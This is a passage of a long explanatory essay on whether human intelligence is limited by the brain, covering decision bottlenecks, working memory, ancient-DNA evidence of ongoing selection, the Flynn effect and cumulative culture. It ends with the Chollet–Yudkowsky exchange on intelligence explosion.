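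These objections refute the claim that the whole brain works at 10 bits a second, and any inference that it does little computing. The narrower claim that people make deliberate choices slowly still holds, and Sauerbrei called the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

### Two decisions at the same moment

Psychologists have studied Jastrow's supposed defect more directly by giving people two simple tasks almost at once. In a typical experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and says which it was, and also sees a letter and presses a matching key. She handles both easily when the letter appears a second after the tone. When it appears a twentieth of a second after, she answers the tone about as fast as usual but responds late to the letter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

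The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving, choosing a response and moving. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds and choosing takes 200. The person then chooses her answer to the tone between 100 and 300 milliseconds. If the letter appears at 50 milliseconds, she has perceived it by 150, but she cannot start choosing a key until the first choice is finished at 300. Her second response is therefore 150 milliseconds late, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 4 metres.

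On this account, people can perceive and move while doing other work, but they usually have to make decisions one at a time. This supports Jastrow's claim about several streams of information, though "freezes up" is an exaggeration, since the second decision is only briefly delayed.

Practice can also shrink the delay, with no change in skull size. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that after a few hours of training, some people could perform two such tasks together with almost no loss. They may have learned to make both choices at once, or to make each choice so quickly that the two rarely overlapped.

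### About four items in mind

A second limit is on working memory, the information a person keeps in mind while using it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is nearer four when people cannot repeat the items to themselves or group them. For example, an experimenter might briefly flash some coloured squares, hide them for a second and show them again with one colour changed. Most people reliably spot the change among three or four squares and begin to miss it when there are more. Some researchers think working memory has no fixed number of slots and instead becomes less precise as items are added, but they agree that its capacity is small.

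An item can contain more than one piece of information. Around 1980 an American student trained himself to repeat 79 random digits, mostly by treating groups of them as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. Training had let him fit more digits into each item, but it had not increased the number of items he could hold in mind. Writing gets around the limit with less effort, since nobody has to remember a long sum that is on paper.

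### Would a larger skull lift the limit?

People who can hold more in working memory tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so lifting these limits might well make people more intelligent. But comparisons with other animals give little reason to expect that a larger brain would lift them. Timothy Buschman and colleagues reported in 2011 that rhesus monkeys could keep about four coloured squares in mind, roughly as many as people can, although a monkey's brain weighs less than a tenth as much as ours. Monkeys have scored lower in other experiments, so the match may not be exact.

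Zheng and Meister argue that the brain already has far more nerve cells than these decisions seem to need. A computer model of just 2,000 nerve cells can reproduce many features of how macaques make simple visual choices. A fruit fly steers, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000, and the human prefrontal cortex, the area most associated with planning, has about 5,000 times as many. A shortage of cells therefore seems unlikely to explain why people can make only one decision at a time.

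The comparison may underestimate how much work a flexible brain has to do. The 2,000-cell model makes one kind of choice, whereas a person can decide on the spot to raise a hand at the word "banana". Zheng and Meister themselves suggest that connecting any signal to any action could take billions of cells. A larger brain might then help, but only if the extra cells formed a second decision-making system that could run alongside the first. Adding cells to the existing system could still leave a person handling decisions one at a time.

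Larger brains do not seem to run faster either. Jiang points out that mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their electrical rhythms kept similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that muscles work at much the same pace in all mammals, and the brain has to match that pace. The similar rhythms suggest that the body may set the brain's pace, though they do not prove that two animals think equally fast. Signals would also have further to travel in a larger brain.

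The same figures are relevant to Jastrow's assumption that a skull of fixed size limits what a person can know. Zheng and Meister estimate the brain's maximum storage capacity at roughly 50 terabytes by multiplying about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells by 5 bits each. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, under a ten-thousandth of that capacity. Even at Angle's 465 bits a second, the total would be about 180 gigabytes, less than 1% of the maximum.

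The maximum is far too high, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, because not every combination of connections would make a working brain. The connections also do the brain's computing, so they cannot serve only as storage. Still, a lifetime of conscious learning seems very unlikely to fill the brain. The slow rate at which people take in information probably limits what they know long before skull size does.

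### Defect or design?

An animal that has to act benefits from making one decision at a time. A deer that tried to flee left and right at once would not escape. Zheng and Meister trace the limit to early sea creatures that used their nervous systems to follow a smell towards food. Such an animal can take only one path at a time, so it doesn't need to steer along several. They suggest that human thought still uses this old system to move among ideas. The theory fits the way memory champions often remember a list, by imagining a walk past its items, but it is hard to test.

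Jastrow's remark that the brain evolved when life was slower is also reasonable. A brain needs to be only as fast as its surroundings demand, so it may be too slow if they speed up. But humans design many of their surroundings to suit themselves. They set speed limits, for example, to suit human drivers. A pace of life that overwhelmed most people would be hard to sustain, because people have to do most of the work themselves.

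The advantage of following one train of thought at a time is much less obvious when a person doesn't have to act yet. A chess player could consider a hundred lines of play at once and still move only one piece, and a party guest could follow every conversation and still reply to just one person. Zheng and Meister call the inability to follow more than one conversation a "deplorable bug, not a feature". They may be right, but a mind with many trains of thought would also have to compare their results and settle on one, and nobody knows how much extra work that would be for a brain. People can already divide a problem among themselves, and many copies of a machine could do the same, but they too have to agree on an answer.

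## Ancient DNA and modern birth records: has human evolution stopped?

If the brain's organization limits people more than its volume does, natural selection might still improve the brain without enlarging the skull. Jastrow ruled this out in his third step, concluding that human evolution is nearly finished, and several famous biologists have made similar claims. But ancient DNA shows that humans kept evolving over the last ten thousand years, and modern birth records make it very likely that they still are. Selection on anything related to intelligence, though, is so slow that it would hardly change average ability in a century.

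### The case that evolution has ended

Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist who rejected Jastrow's reading of the fossils, agreed with him on this point. PBS's *Are We Still Evolving?* quotes Gould as saying there had been "no biological change in humans in 40,000 or 50,000 years". McAuliffe's *They Don't Make Homo Sapiens Like They Used To* (2009) reports that he also thought natural selection had "almost become irrelevant" to people, and that they had built all of civilization with the same body and brain.

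Gould's reason came from punctuated equilibrium, a theory he had helped to develop. It holds that a species changes mostly in a short burst when it branches off from its parent species, then stays much the same for a very long time. "Successful species don't go anywhere," he told an interviewer, and *Homo sapiens*, at about 200,000 years old, was still early in its stable period. But the theory rests mainly on the shapes of fossils. A population could acquire a new defence against disease, or change how its nerve cells connect, without leaving any trace in its bones.

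Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London, gave different reasons for thinking that human evolution was ending, mainly that fewer older men were fathering children (reported by UPI, 2008). Men make sperm throughout their lives, and each cell division can introduce a copying error, so fewer older fathers means fewer new mutations. About 300 divisions separate the sperm that produced a 29-year-old father from the sperm he passes on, and for a 50-year-old the number is well over a thousand.

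In the public lecture *Is Human Evolution Over?*, Jones (2015) added two more reasons. The first was that nearly everyone now survives childhood. In England and Wales, about 35% of people born in 1601 lived to 21, compared with 58% of those born in 1801 and 99% in 2001. The second was that people now travel and marry across the world, which leaves few small, isolated groups in which a rare variant can become common by chance. He concluded that "the Darwin machine has come, in some senses, to a stop", though he limited the claim to the developed world and to the time being.

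In 2013 the broadcaster David Attenborough made the argument from child survival more bluntly. The Independent reported that he told the Radio Times "we've stopped evolving" because people can now rear at least 95% of their babies. In Dawn's *Humans have stopped evolving, says Attenborough* (2013), he added that culture was still evolving "with extraordinary swiftness". On this view, medicine, heating and farming protect people from the dangers that once determined who had descendants.

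### What natural selection needs

Natural selection works on inherited differences in how many children people have, and early death is only one cause of those differences. Suppose everyone in a country lives to 80 and half the people carry a certain genetic variant. If carriers have 2.1 children on average and everyone else has 1.9, and children reliably inherit the variant, 52.5% of the next generation will carry it. After ten generations, the share will be 73%.

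Discover made this objection to Attenborough, noting that some people choose to have no children while others have many. Jones's answer was that family sizes have also become more alike. He used a measure that geneticists call the opportunity for selection, which combines differences in survival and in number of children. It fell by half in The Gambia within about 25 years, and he said it was 90% lower among middle-class Indians than among hill tribes who lived more like early farmers.

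The opportunity for selection is the variance in the number of surviving children divided by the square of the average, so it depends on how much families differ relative to their size. Suppose equal numbers of couples in a village raise four, six and eight children. The opportunity for selection is 0.07. In a city where equal numbers of couples raise none, one, two and three, it is 0.56, even though family sizes vary less in absolute terms. A real village with high child mortality could easily have a higher figure than the city, as Jones's examples suggest, but the city's figure is still well above zero.

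The opportunity for selection is also only an upper limit on how strong selection can be. If a flood drowns half the children in a valley regardless of their genes, the opportunity is large but there is no selection. A society with little variation in family size can still have selection if inherited traits explain some of that variation.

Jones overlooks the number of births in his argument about mutation. Any particular one-letter change in human DNA arises in very roughly one birth in 100 million. Ten thousand years ago, when there were perhaps 5 million people, it would have appeared once every few centuries. With about 130 million births a year, it now appears about once a year, and a modest fall in the age of fathers makes little difference to that rate. Selection on intelligence wouldn't depend on new mutations anyway, because thousands of variants that affect it slightly are already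 common.

Large mixed populations reduce random change, as Jones said, but they also help natural selection, because chance is less likely to outweigh a small advantage. The anthropologist John Hawks replied to Jones on his own website that selected variants would spread faster in a mixed future population than they could through the loosely connected groups of 200 years ago.

Culture can also create selection instead of blocking it. One example from Jones's lecture is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Most of the world's adults lack it, but it became common in northern Europe and among the Fulani of West Africa after people there began to keep cattle for milk. The variants responsible would have been useless without dairy farming.

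### Did human evolution speed up?

Hawks and his colleagues had already made a much stronger claim in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), that selection had become much faster over the last 40,000 years because a growing population produced more mutations and new ways of living made more of them useful. LabOnline's *The evolutionary fast lane* (2007) reported their estimate that selection in the past 5,000 years had been about 100 times as fast as in any other period.

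Hawks and colleagues looked for long stretches of DNA that many people share. When a variant spreads quickly, the DNA on either side spreads with it. In each generation, chromosomes swap pieces and shorten the shared stretch, so a long stretch around a common variant suggests that the variant spread recently. They found too many young stretches to fit a steady rate of evolution. They calculated that if selection had always been that fast, people today would have less than a tenth of their actual genetic variation.

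The method misses old episodes of selection once a variant has spread to everyone or its shared stretch of DNA has broken up, which makes recent selection look more common than it was. The researchers tried to correct for this, but their correction depends on assumptions about population history. Migrations and population bottlenecks can also produce long shared stretches without any selection. In 2011 Ryan Hernandez and colleagues found that new mutations had rarely spread rapidly through the whole human population in the last 250,000 years.

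Hawks also told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that people today differ more from people who lived 5,000 years ago than those people differed from Neanderthals. This cannot be true of the whole genome, because the Neanderthal line separated from ours more than half a million years ago. It could be true only of the number of recently favoured variants, and that number is disputed.

### Two genes for brain size

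Two brain genes seemed for a while to show that human intelligence was still evolving. People born with two broken copies of either microcephalin or ASPM have microcephaly, in which the brain may reach only about a third of normal volume. In 2005 Bruce Lahn's team at the University of Chicago reported in Science that new versions of both genes had spread unusually fast. The new version of microcephalin arose about 37,000 years ago and had reached a frequency of about 70% worldwide. The team estimated that the new version of ASPM arose about 5,800 years ago, with a range of 500 to 14,000 years.

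Tests soon found no sign that the new versions made brains larger or better, as many readers had assumed. In 2006 Roger Woods and colleagues scanned 120 people and found no link between the versions they carried and brain volume, though a study that small could have missed a modest effect. The next year Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, who had led the work on ASPM, and colleagues looked for a link with IQ scores in about 2,400 people and found none. A sample of that size would probably have revealed an effect of two or three IQ points.

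Other geneticists doubted that selection had favoured the new versions. Mathias Currat and colleagues showed in 2006 that migration and population growth could produce the same patterns, and Fuli Yu and colleagues reported in 2007 that the pattern at ASPM was not unusual compared with the rest of the genome. The original inference also had a gap, because a gene can be essential for growing a normal brain without having any version that grows a better one.

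### DNA from 15,836 ancient people

Researchers can now avoid much of this guesswork by extracting DNA from old bones and teeth and seeing how common a variant was at different dates. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, is the largest study of this kind. It covers 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. A preprint, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024), used 8,433 ancient people.

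The main difficulty is that variants also become common when people move. If herders from the steppe settle in Europe and have many children, all their variants become more common, including useless ones. The Harvard team therefore measured how closely everyone in the sample was related, and used this to predict how common a variant should be in each place and period. They then tested whether knowing the date improved the prediction. A variant that kept becoming more common everywhere, by more than ancestry could explain, had probably been under selection.

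The researchers found 479 separate places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99%. Using a looser standard, they estimated more than 3,800. The favoured variants affect skin colour, blood groups and resistance to disease, among other traits. Typically, a person with two copies of a favoured variant left about 0.9% more descendants per generation than a person with none. At that rate, a variant takes about 5,500 years to rise from a frequency of 10% to 20%.

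The number 479 depends on the threshold the researchers chose. Their raw statistics were far too large for the standard threshold, so they set a new one by checking the variants against genetic studies of living people. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more often linked to some modern trait, until the share levelled off. The researchers inferred that nearly all the signals beyond that point were real. Simulations supported this inference, but 20 of the 38 locations that earlier studies had reported as selected did not pass the new test, which is a reason for caution.

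In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) found only 31 clear signals of selection among 7,244 people from five regions of the world. This doesn't refute the larger count of 479, because a smaller sample split between five regions can detect only the strongest selection. But it does mean that much of the evidence for widespread recent selection comes from one team's method applied to one part of the world. Even if some of the 479 are mistakes, the claim that nothing biological has changed in 40,000 years would still be wrong.

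Akbari and colleagues also studied traits that depend on many genetic variants. They used polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the variants' small effects, as measured in living people. The table shows how the average score for several traits changed, in standard deviations of the score among people today.

| Polygenic score for | Change over 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
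| Household income | +1.12 |
| Scores on intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |
| Height | No significant change |
| Brain volume | No significant change |

The genetic score for intelligence test performance rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago and has been nearly flat since. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also found a rising genetic score for general cognition, in 3,244 ancient people from the same region. It found no change in a second score, based on parts of the genome that evolved quickly in human ancestors and seem to affect language. The two studies probably used many of the same skeletons, so their agreement on cognition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

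The flat score for brain volume is relevant to the dispute over whether skulls shrank after the Ice Age. If natural selection had reduced brain size by about one SD in a few thousand years, this score should probably have fallen. The result is therefore evidence that poor food and disease, rather than genes, made skulls smaller, but it is weak evidence because genetic studies of brain volume have been far smaller than those of schooling, which makes the score less accurate. Taken at face value, the table shows the opposite of what we would expect from Jastrow's argument, since variants linked to higher test scores became more common while those linked to larger brains did not.

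### Why an ancient person's score can mislead

The table shows a rise of 0.74 SDs in a polygenic score for intelligence, not in intelligence itself, where 0.74 SDs would be 11 IQ points. The score is a poor predictor even among living Europeans, where its correlation with test results is around 0.25. With that correlation, this rise predicts a gain of about 3 IQ points (0.74 × 0.25 × 15). The gain would be several times larger if the many variants that the score misses moved in the same direction, but it could be zero if the score doesn't predict ability in ancient people at all.

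Each variant's weight in the score reflects the society in which researchers measured it. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would then predict poor reading, though they have no effect on the brain. A geneticist who applied that country's score to Bronze Age skeletons would conclude that red-haired people had been less able, even though nobody could read then. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, which also reports scores for ancient Europeans, warns that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance shaped by western education.

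Another problem is that many of the variants in a score have no effect of their own and only tend to be inherited together with a nearby variant that does. The pairing differs between populations, so the score becomes less accurate in people who are only distantly related to the original sample. Alicia Martin and colleagues reported in 2019 that scores built from data on Europeans were, on average, less than a third as accurate in people of African ancestry. Scores can also become less accurate in people who lived long ago. A score also leaves out any variant that has since disappeared, so it could miss useful variants that an ancient population had.

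Migration can produce a false trend too. When Akbari and colleagues ignored ancestry, the score for height appeared to change over time, and the trend was extremely statistically significant, but it disappeared once they corrected for ancestry.

The researchers checked the result for schooling in two ways. They recalculated it with effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry is unconnected to the ancient migrations into Europe, and the rise remained. They also used effects measured within families and again found a rise, though it was barely significant. These checks make it likely that selection favoured many of the variants, but they can't show what the variants did for people who had no schools. For example, variants linked to test scores overlap with variants linked to less body fat, so selection may have favoured a change in how people stored energy, with the change in test scores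 as a side effect.

The study also does not support claims that West Eurasians evolved higher intelligence than other people. It includes no ancient DNA from other regions for comparison, and scores are least reliable for comparing populations.

### Who has children now

For recent generations, researchers can compare people's polygenic scores with how many children they had, as Augustine Kong and colleagues did in 2017 for more than 100,000 Icelanders. People with higher scores for schooling had children later and had slightly fewer of them, especially if they were women. This was true even among people with the same number of years in school, so time spent studying cannot fully explain it. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

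Jonathan Beauchamp found the same tendency in 2016 among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation, all else being equal. In 2022 David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui examined 33 polygenic scores in more than 400,000 British people. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health generally predicted fewer children.

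Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggested an economic reason. Raising a child takes time, so parents who could earn a high wage give up more income to do it. They can also afford more children, so higher wages could lead to either fewer children or more. In their data, the tendency was strongest among people who were poorer, had become parents young, or did not live with a partner, and it reversed among older parents. Selection of this kind depends on wages, childcare and contraception, all of which can change within a generation.

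All three studies cover people of European descent in rich countries, and the British volunteers were healthier and better educated than the population as a whole, so the results may not hold for other groups. Still, all three found selection in the same direction, which refutes the claim that low child mortality has ended natural selection.

Akbari and colleagues found that the score for schooling rose by 0.63 SDs in 10,000 years. The Icelandic decline of 0.01 SDs per decade would undo that rise in about 630 years. The comparison is rough because the two studies built their scores from different data, but it suggests that selection on these variants is now several times faster than its long-term average, and in the opposite direction.

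### How far average ability would move in a century

Plant and animal breeders have a simple formula for how much a trait changes in one generation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average parent and the average member of the same generation, counting each parent once per child. Heritability here is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If a farmer breeds only from cows that give 10 litres more milk than average, and the heritability is 0.3, the calves will grow up to give on average 3 litres more than the previous generation. The rest of the parents' advantage came from good feeding or luck, which the calves do not inherit.

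Beauchamp's figure of a month and a half is the response to selection, meaning the change passed on to the next generation. If the heritability of schooling is about 0.4, a common estimate from twin studies, the average parent had a little under four months less schooling than the average person (1.5 ÷ 0.4). This gap, called the selection differential, is about an eighth of an SD, since the SD of schooling among Americans of that generation was about two and a half years.

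If the same gap applied to intelligence, an eighth of an SD would be about 1.9 IQ points. With a heritability of 0.5, average IQ would fall by 0.5 × 1.9, or slightly less than 1 point, per generation. A century contains about three and a half generations, so the total fall would be about 3 points.

That estimate is probably too high, because schooling and intelligence are different traits. If people with less schooling have more children, and schooling correlates with IQ at about 0.5, the gap in IQ would be only half as large and the loss about 1.6 points. Kong and colleagues estimated the Icelandic decline at 0.04 IQ points per decade from the variants they could measure, and perhaps 0.3 if all the relevant variants were declining in the same way. At those rates, the loss over a century would be between 0.4 and 3 points.

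Beauchamp warned against projecting his estimate beyond a single generation, so the calculation for a century shows only how small the effect would be if present conditions lasted. Jones's lecture describes how the Victorian scientist Francis Galton feared that people he considered inferior were having too many children, and how his ideas led to the eugenics movement and its disasters. A possible loss of 1 to 3 points per century is no emergency, since changes in people's surroundings raised average scores by about that much every decade in many countries during the twentieth century.

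### Too slow for whom?

Jastrow's claim that human evolution is nearly finished is false, but his claim that raw human intelligence "is changing slowly, if at all" fits the evidence well. Even if selection began to raise average intelligence by 3 IQ points per century, the average would take 500 years to rise by one SD (15 points), while computing power growing at Jastrow's rate would multiply about 3 trillion times in a single century. More computing power does not mean proportionally more intelligence, but the gap is so large that natural selection would be very unlikely to keep pace. Parents who selected embryos for intelligence might change the average faster, because they would not have to wait for small differences in family size to add up.

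Whether human evolution is too slow to matter depends on how soon the successor arrives. If machines overtake people within decades or centuries, natural selection will have barely changed human ability by then. But Jastrow had no reason to treat the human brain as fixed over his longer timescale of about a million years, since the ancient DNA shows measurable genetic change within about 10,000 years.

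## Rising IQ scores and shared knowledge: gains without genetic change

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by almost 30 points between 1909 and 2013, although natural selection barely changes average ability in a century. People became far better at solving the puzzles in these tests than their great-grandparents, despite having much the same genes. What people can do can therefore improve even if the brain has stopped evolving. The brain may still set an upper limit, but the evidence for one is much weaker.

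### The Flynn effect

Publishers of IQ tests reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides any change between generations. The change appears when people take both an old and a new version. A group that averages 100 on a new test might average 106 on one from twenty years earlier. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* recounts how James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found in 1984 that American scores had risen 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers now call this rise the Flynn effect.

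In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) pooled results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found that the gains depended on the type of test.

| Type of test | Typical task | Average gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Find the next number in a series | 4.1 points |
| Spatial | Recognize a cube after rotation | 3.0 points |
| Full test | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 points |
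| Knowledge | Define a word or name a capital city | 2.1 points |

The pace also varied. Scores on full tests rose by 7.2 points per decade between the 1920s and 1935, by only 2.1 from 1935 to 1947, and by 3.0 from 1947 to 1976. The gains then shrank again, and on knowledge tests they almost stopped after 1987.

If scores rose by 2.8 points per decade, a person with an average score in 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013, low enough that a doctor today might consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Most adults in 1909 had no such disability, since they ran farms and businesses and followed the politics of their day. The rise in scores therefore can't reflect a rise in everything that people mean by intelligence.

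### Schooling, food and abstract thinking

Schooling is the best-supported cause. Norway lengthened compulsory education from seven years to nine during the 1960s, but some districts did so earlier than others, so researchers could compare boys of the same age with different amounts of schooling. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway estimated in 2012 that each extra year raised a man's IQ at 19 by 3.7 points. But Pietschnig and Voracek point out that scores also rose among children too young for school, and that the largest gains came on reasoning puzzles, which depend little on what schools teach.

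Better food and health could explain gains in small children. American companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924, and James Feyrer and colleagues estimated in 2017 that this raised scores by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population. Averaged over everyone, that is roughly a decade's worth of the American rise. A general lack of food may matter less than the lack of a particular nutrient. Dutch men whose mothers went hungry during pregnancy in the famine of 1944–45 scored as well at 19 as other men, although some of the worst-affected babies may not have lived to take the test.

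Improved nutrition probably enlarged brains too, but larger brains explain little of the rise in scores. The growth in skull volume over forty years in the Framingham study predicts a gain of only about 2 points. American scores rose by about 3 points per decade, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, or 12 points in forty years. Brain growth would account for a sixth of that gain, or a third if its effect were twice as large. DeCarli and colleagues also found that most of the extra tissue was not in the cortex. After they adjusted for age, white matter had grown by 7.7%, while the grey matter of the cortex had grown by only 2.2%, which could be due to chance.

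Flynn emphasized habits of thought. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white, and that a certain place is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there were, some answered that they had never been there and couldn't say. Flynn, quoted by st.network, describes such people as resistant to "deducing the hypothetical" and to sorting real things into abstract classes. Intelligence tests reward both kinds of reasoning. Flynn also points out that 3% of Americans had mentally demanding jobs in 1900, compared with 35% now.

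The villagers' answers were sensible for people who seldom had reason to argue from premises they couldn't check. If Flynn is right, their grandchildren could score much higher mainly because school and work had taught them to take hypothetical questions seriously. The World Economic Forum's *Can economic reasoning play a role in cognitive science?* (2022) gives some evidence for the effect of work, citing a Swedish study of men born between 1962 and 1975 that attributes about a third of their gain in reasoning to changes in what employers rewarded. That figure comes from an economic model, so it is less certain than Brinch and Galloway's estimate for schooling.

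### Norway's scores rose and then fell

Norway's army tests nearly all young men, so its records are unusually complete. Reason reports that the average IQ was 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975, and 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers attributed the decline to genes, suggesting that less able parents were having more children.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing brothers. If lower-scoring families were having more children, the national average would fall, but younger brothers would not have worse genes than older ones. Brothers born a few years apart should then show no decline in scores beyond the usual small disadvantage of being born later.

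Among men born after 1975, scores fell about as fast between brothers as across families, by an estimated 0.33 and 0.34 points per year of birth. During the earlier rise, the estimated gains were 0.20 points per year between brothers and 0.18 across families. The estimated falls are steeper than the raw averages suggest because Bratsberg and Rogeberg corrected for missing scores. More and more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers.

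The close match depends partly on such corrections. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that a simpler method also found a decline within families, but a much smaller one. Causes that differ between families may therefore explain some of the fall, but genes could explain very little of it. Low-scoring men were not having more children in these data, and the high estimate for genetic decline in Iceland, 0.3 points per decade, is less than a tenth of Norway's fall.

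Nobody has established what caused the fall in Norway. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, mentions suggestions that young men now rely on digital tools for arithmetic and that the test's vocabulary is out of date. Scores have fallen elsewhere too. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites an earlier review that found declines in seven European countries. According to Flynn, American scores were still rising in 2014.

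### General intelligence or particular skills?

People who sprint well also tend to jump well. But if a country trained everyone to sprint, its people would sprint faster without jumping any better. Similarly, scores on some mental tests could rise while general intelligence stayed the same.

This apparently happened in Norway. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined the three parts of the army's test, which has not changed since 1954. Scores rose mostly on the figure puzzles and later fell on the word and arithmetic parts. Neither change looked like a change in general ability, but with only three parts, it is hard to separate what they share from what is specific to each.

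Pietschnig and Voracek also concluded that general intelligence had not risen. They assumed that knowledge tests measure it best and reasoning tests worst, and scores had risen less on the knowledge tests. Many psychologists would reverse that ranking, since solving unfamiliar puzzles is close to what they mean by general intelligence. The same data would then support the conclusion that general intelligence had risen, because the largest gains came on the best measure.

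A question can also become easier or harder for reasons unrelated to ability, as when a word drops out of use. One study reported that French scores fell between 1999 and 2009, but the fall disappeared when other researchers checked whether individual questions still worked the same way. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and reports the same check on an Austrian test, which passed. Among 1,392 Austrians, scores on all six parts of the test rose between 2005 and 2018. Scores on the different parts were slightly less correlated in 2018 than in 2005, but the difference could have been due to chance.

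The Austrian result could reflect a general improvement. But *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a summary of more than 3,000 score changes since 1909, found trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year on some skills to a gain of 0.30 on others. Such varied changes look more like particular skills responding to what people practise. Either reading weakens Jastrow's argument, because a fixed set of genes evidently allowed large gains in reasoning. Given the recent falls, however, we can't assume that the gains would have continued for ever.

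### The sapient paradox

Test scores cover only a century. Over a longer period, accumulated knowledge has changed what people can do far more. Each generation inherits tools and ideas and adds to them, so people use things no individual could have invented alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture.

In 1996 the British archaeologist Colin Renfrew drew attention to what he later called the sapient paradox, the long delay between the appearance of modern humans and the rise of farming and cities. People with modern bodies, and probably modern brains, had existed for well over 50,000 years before anyone built a town. Farming began only about 11,500 years ago, and the first cities appeared about 6,000 years after that.

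Renfrew argued that settled life changed how people thought. A band that moves camp every few weeks can own little, but villagers could store grain, build monuments and treat certain objects as valuable. These practices gave them new ideas, such as measured weight and wealth.

Others doubt there is much of a paradox. People were making shell beads more than 100,000 years ago, so symbolic behaviour did not suddenly begin with villages. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was nearly impossible during the last Ice Age, when the air held less carbon dioxide and the climate could swing sharply within a human lifetime. This fits the timing well, because people in the Near East, China and the Americas independently began farming within a few thousand years of the end of the Ice Age.

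That timing is also strong evidence against a late genetic breakthrough. The ancestors of Native Americans had lost contact with the other groups thousands of years earlier, so no new mutation could have spread to every group. The ancient DNA contains hints that selection may have affected learning in West Eurasia during the same period, but people elsewhere founded farming societies without that change.

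### Population size and the tools of Tasmania

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the number of people who learn from one another determines how complicated their tools can become. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but occasionally a lucky or inventive learner does better, and the next generation copies them instead. A larger group is more likely to include such a learner.

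The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely the copies vary. The natural logarithm, ln N, grows slowly, so a skill that is slightly harder to copy needs a much larger population. If α is 7 times β, the skill improves in any group of more than about 600 learners. If α is 9 times β, it takes about 4,500.

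Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 people living there had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded, without the bone tools, fishing nets or spear-throwers known on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish but stopped doing both during the last few thousand years. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to keep its more difficult skills, which would mean that a people can lose technology with no change in their brains.

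Critics have interpreted the same evidence differently. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on climate and food supply than on population size, and that Tasmanian tools were adequate for Tasmania. Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and other game supplied more fat. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues also challenged the model's central assumption that people learn from the best craftsman available, because children in many small societies learn mostly from their parents.

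Evidence from the Pacific supports the idea better. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten island societies and found that larger populations generally had more kinds of tool. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds, while Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, had about 1,100 people and 13. Ten societies is a small sample, but the islanders all fished in similar seas, which weakens the objection about climate. Population size probably matters to some extent, even if Tasmania is a poor example.

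### Is most human intelligence outside the skull?

François Chollet, a French software engineer then at Google, took this line of thought furthest. In a 2017 essay, he argued against the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one and so leave humans far behind. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the essay's opening.

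Chollet objected that a brain is only one part of the system that solves problems, along with language, tools, books and institutions. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". An engineer's twin raised 20,000 years ago could never have designed a steel bridge, despite having the same brain. On this view, Jastrow was wrong to focus on skull capacity, which matters much less once most knowledge is stored outside the brain.

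Francois Chollet mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the world. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of how a chimpanzee might see a human.

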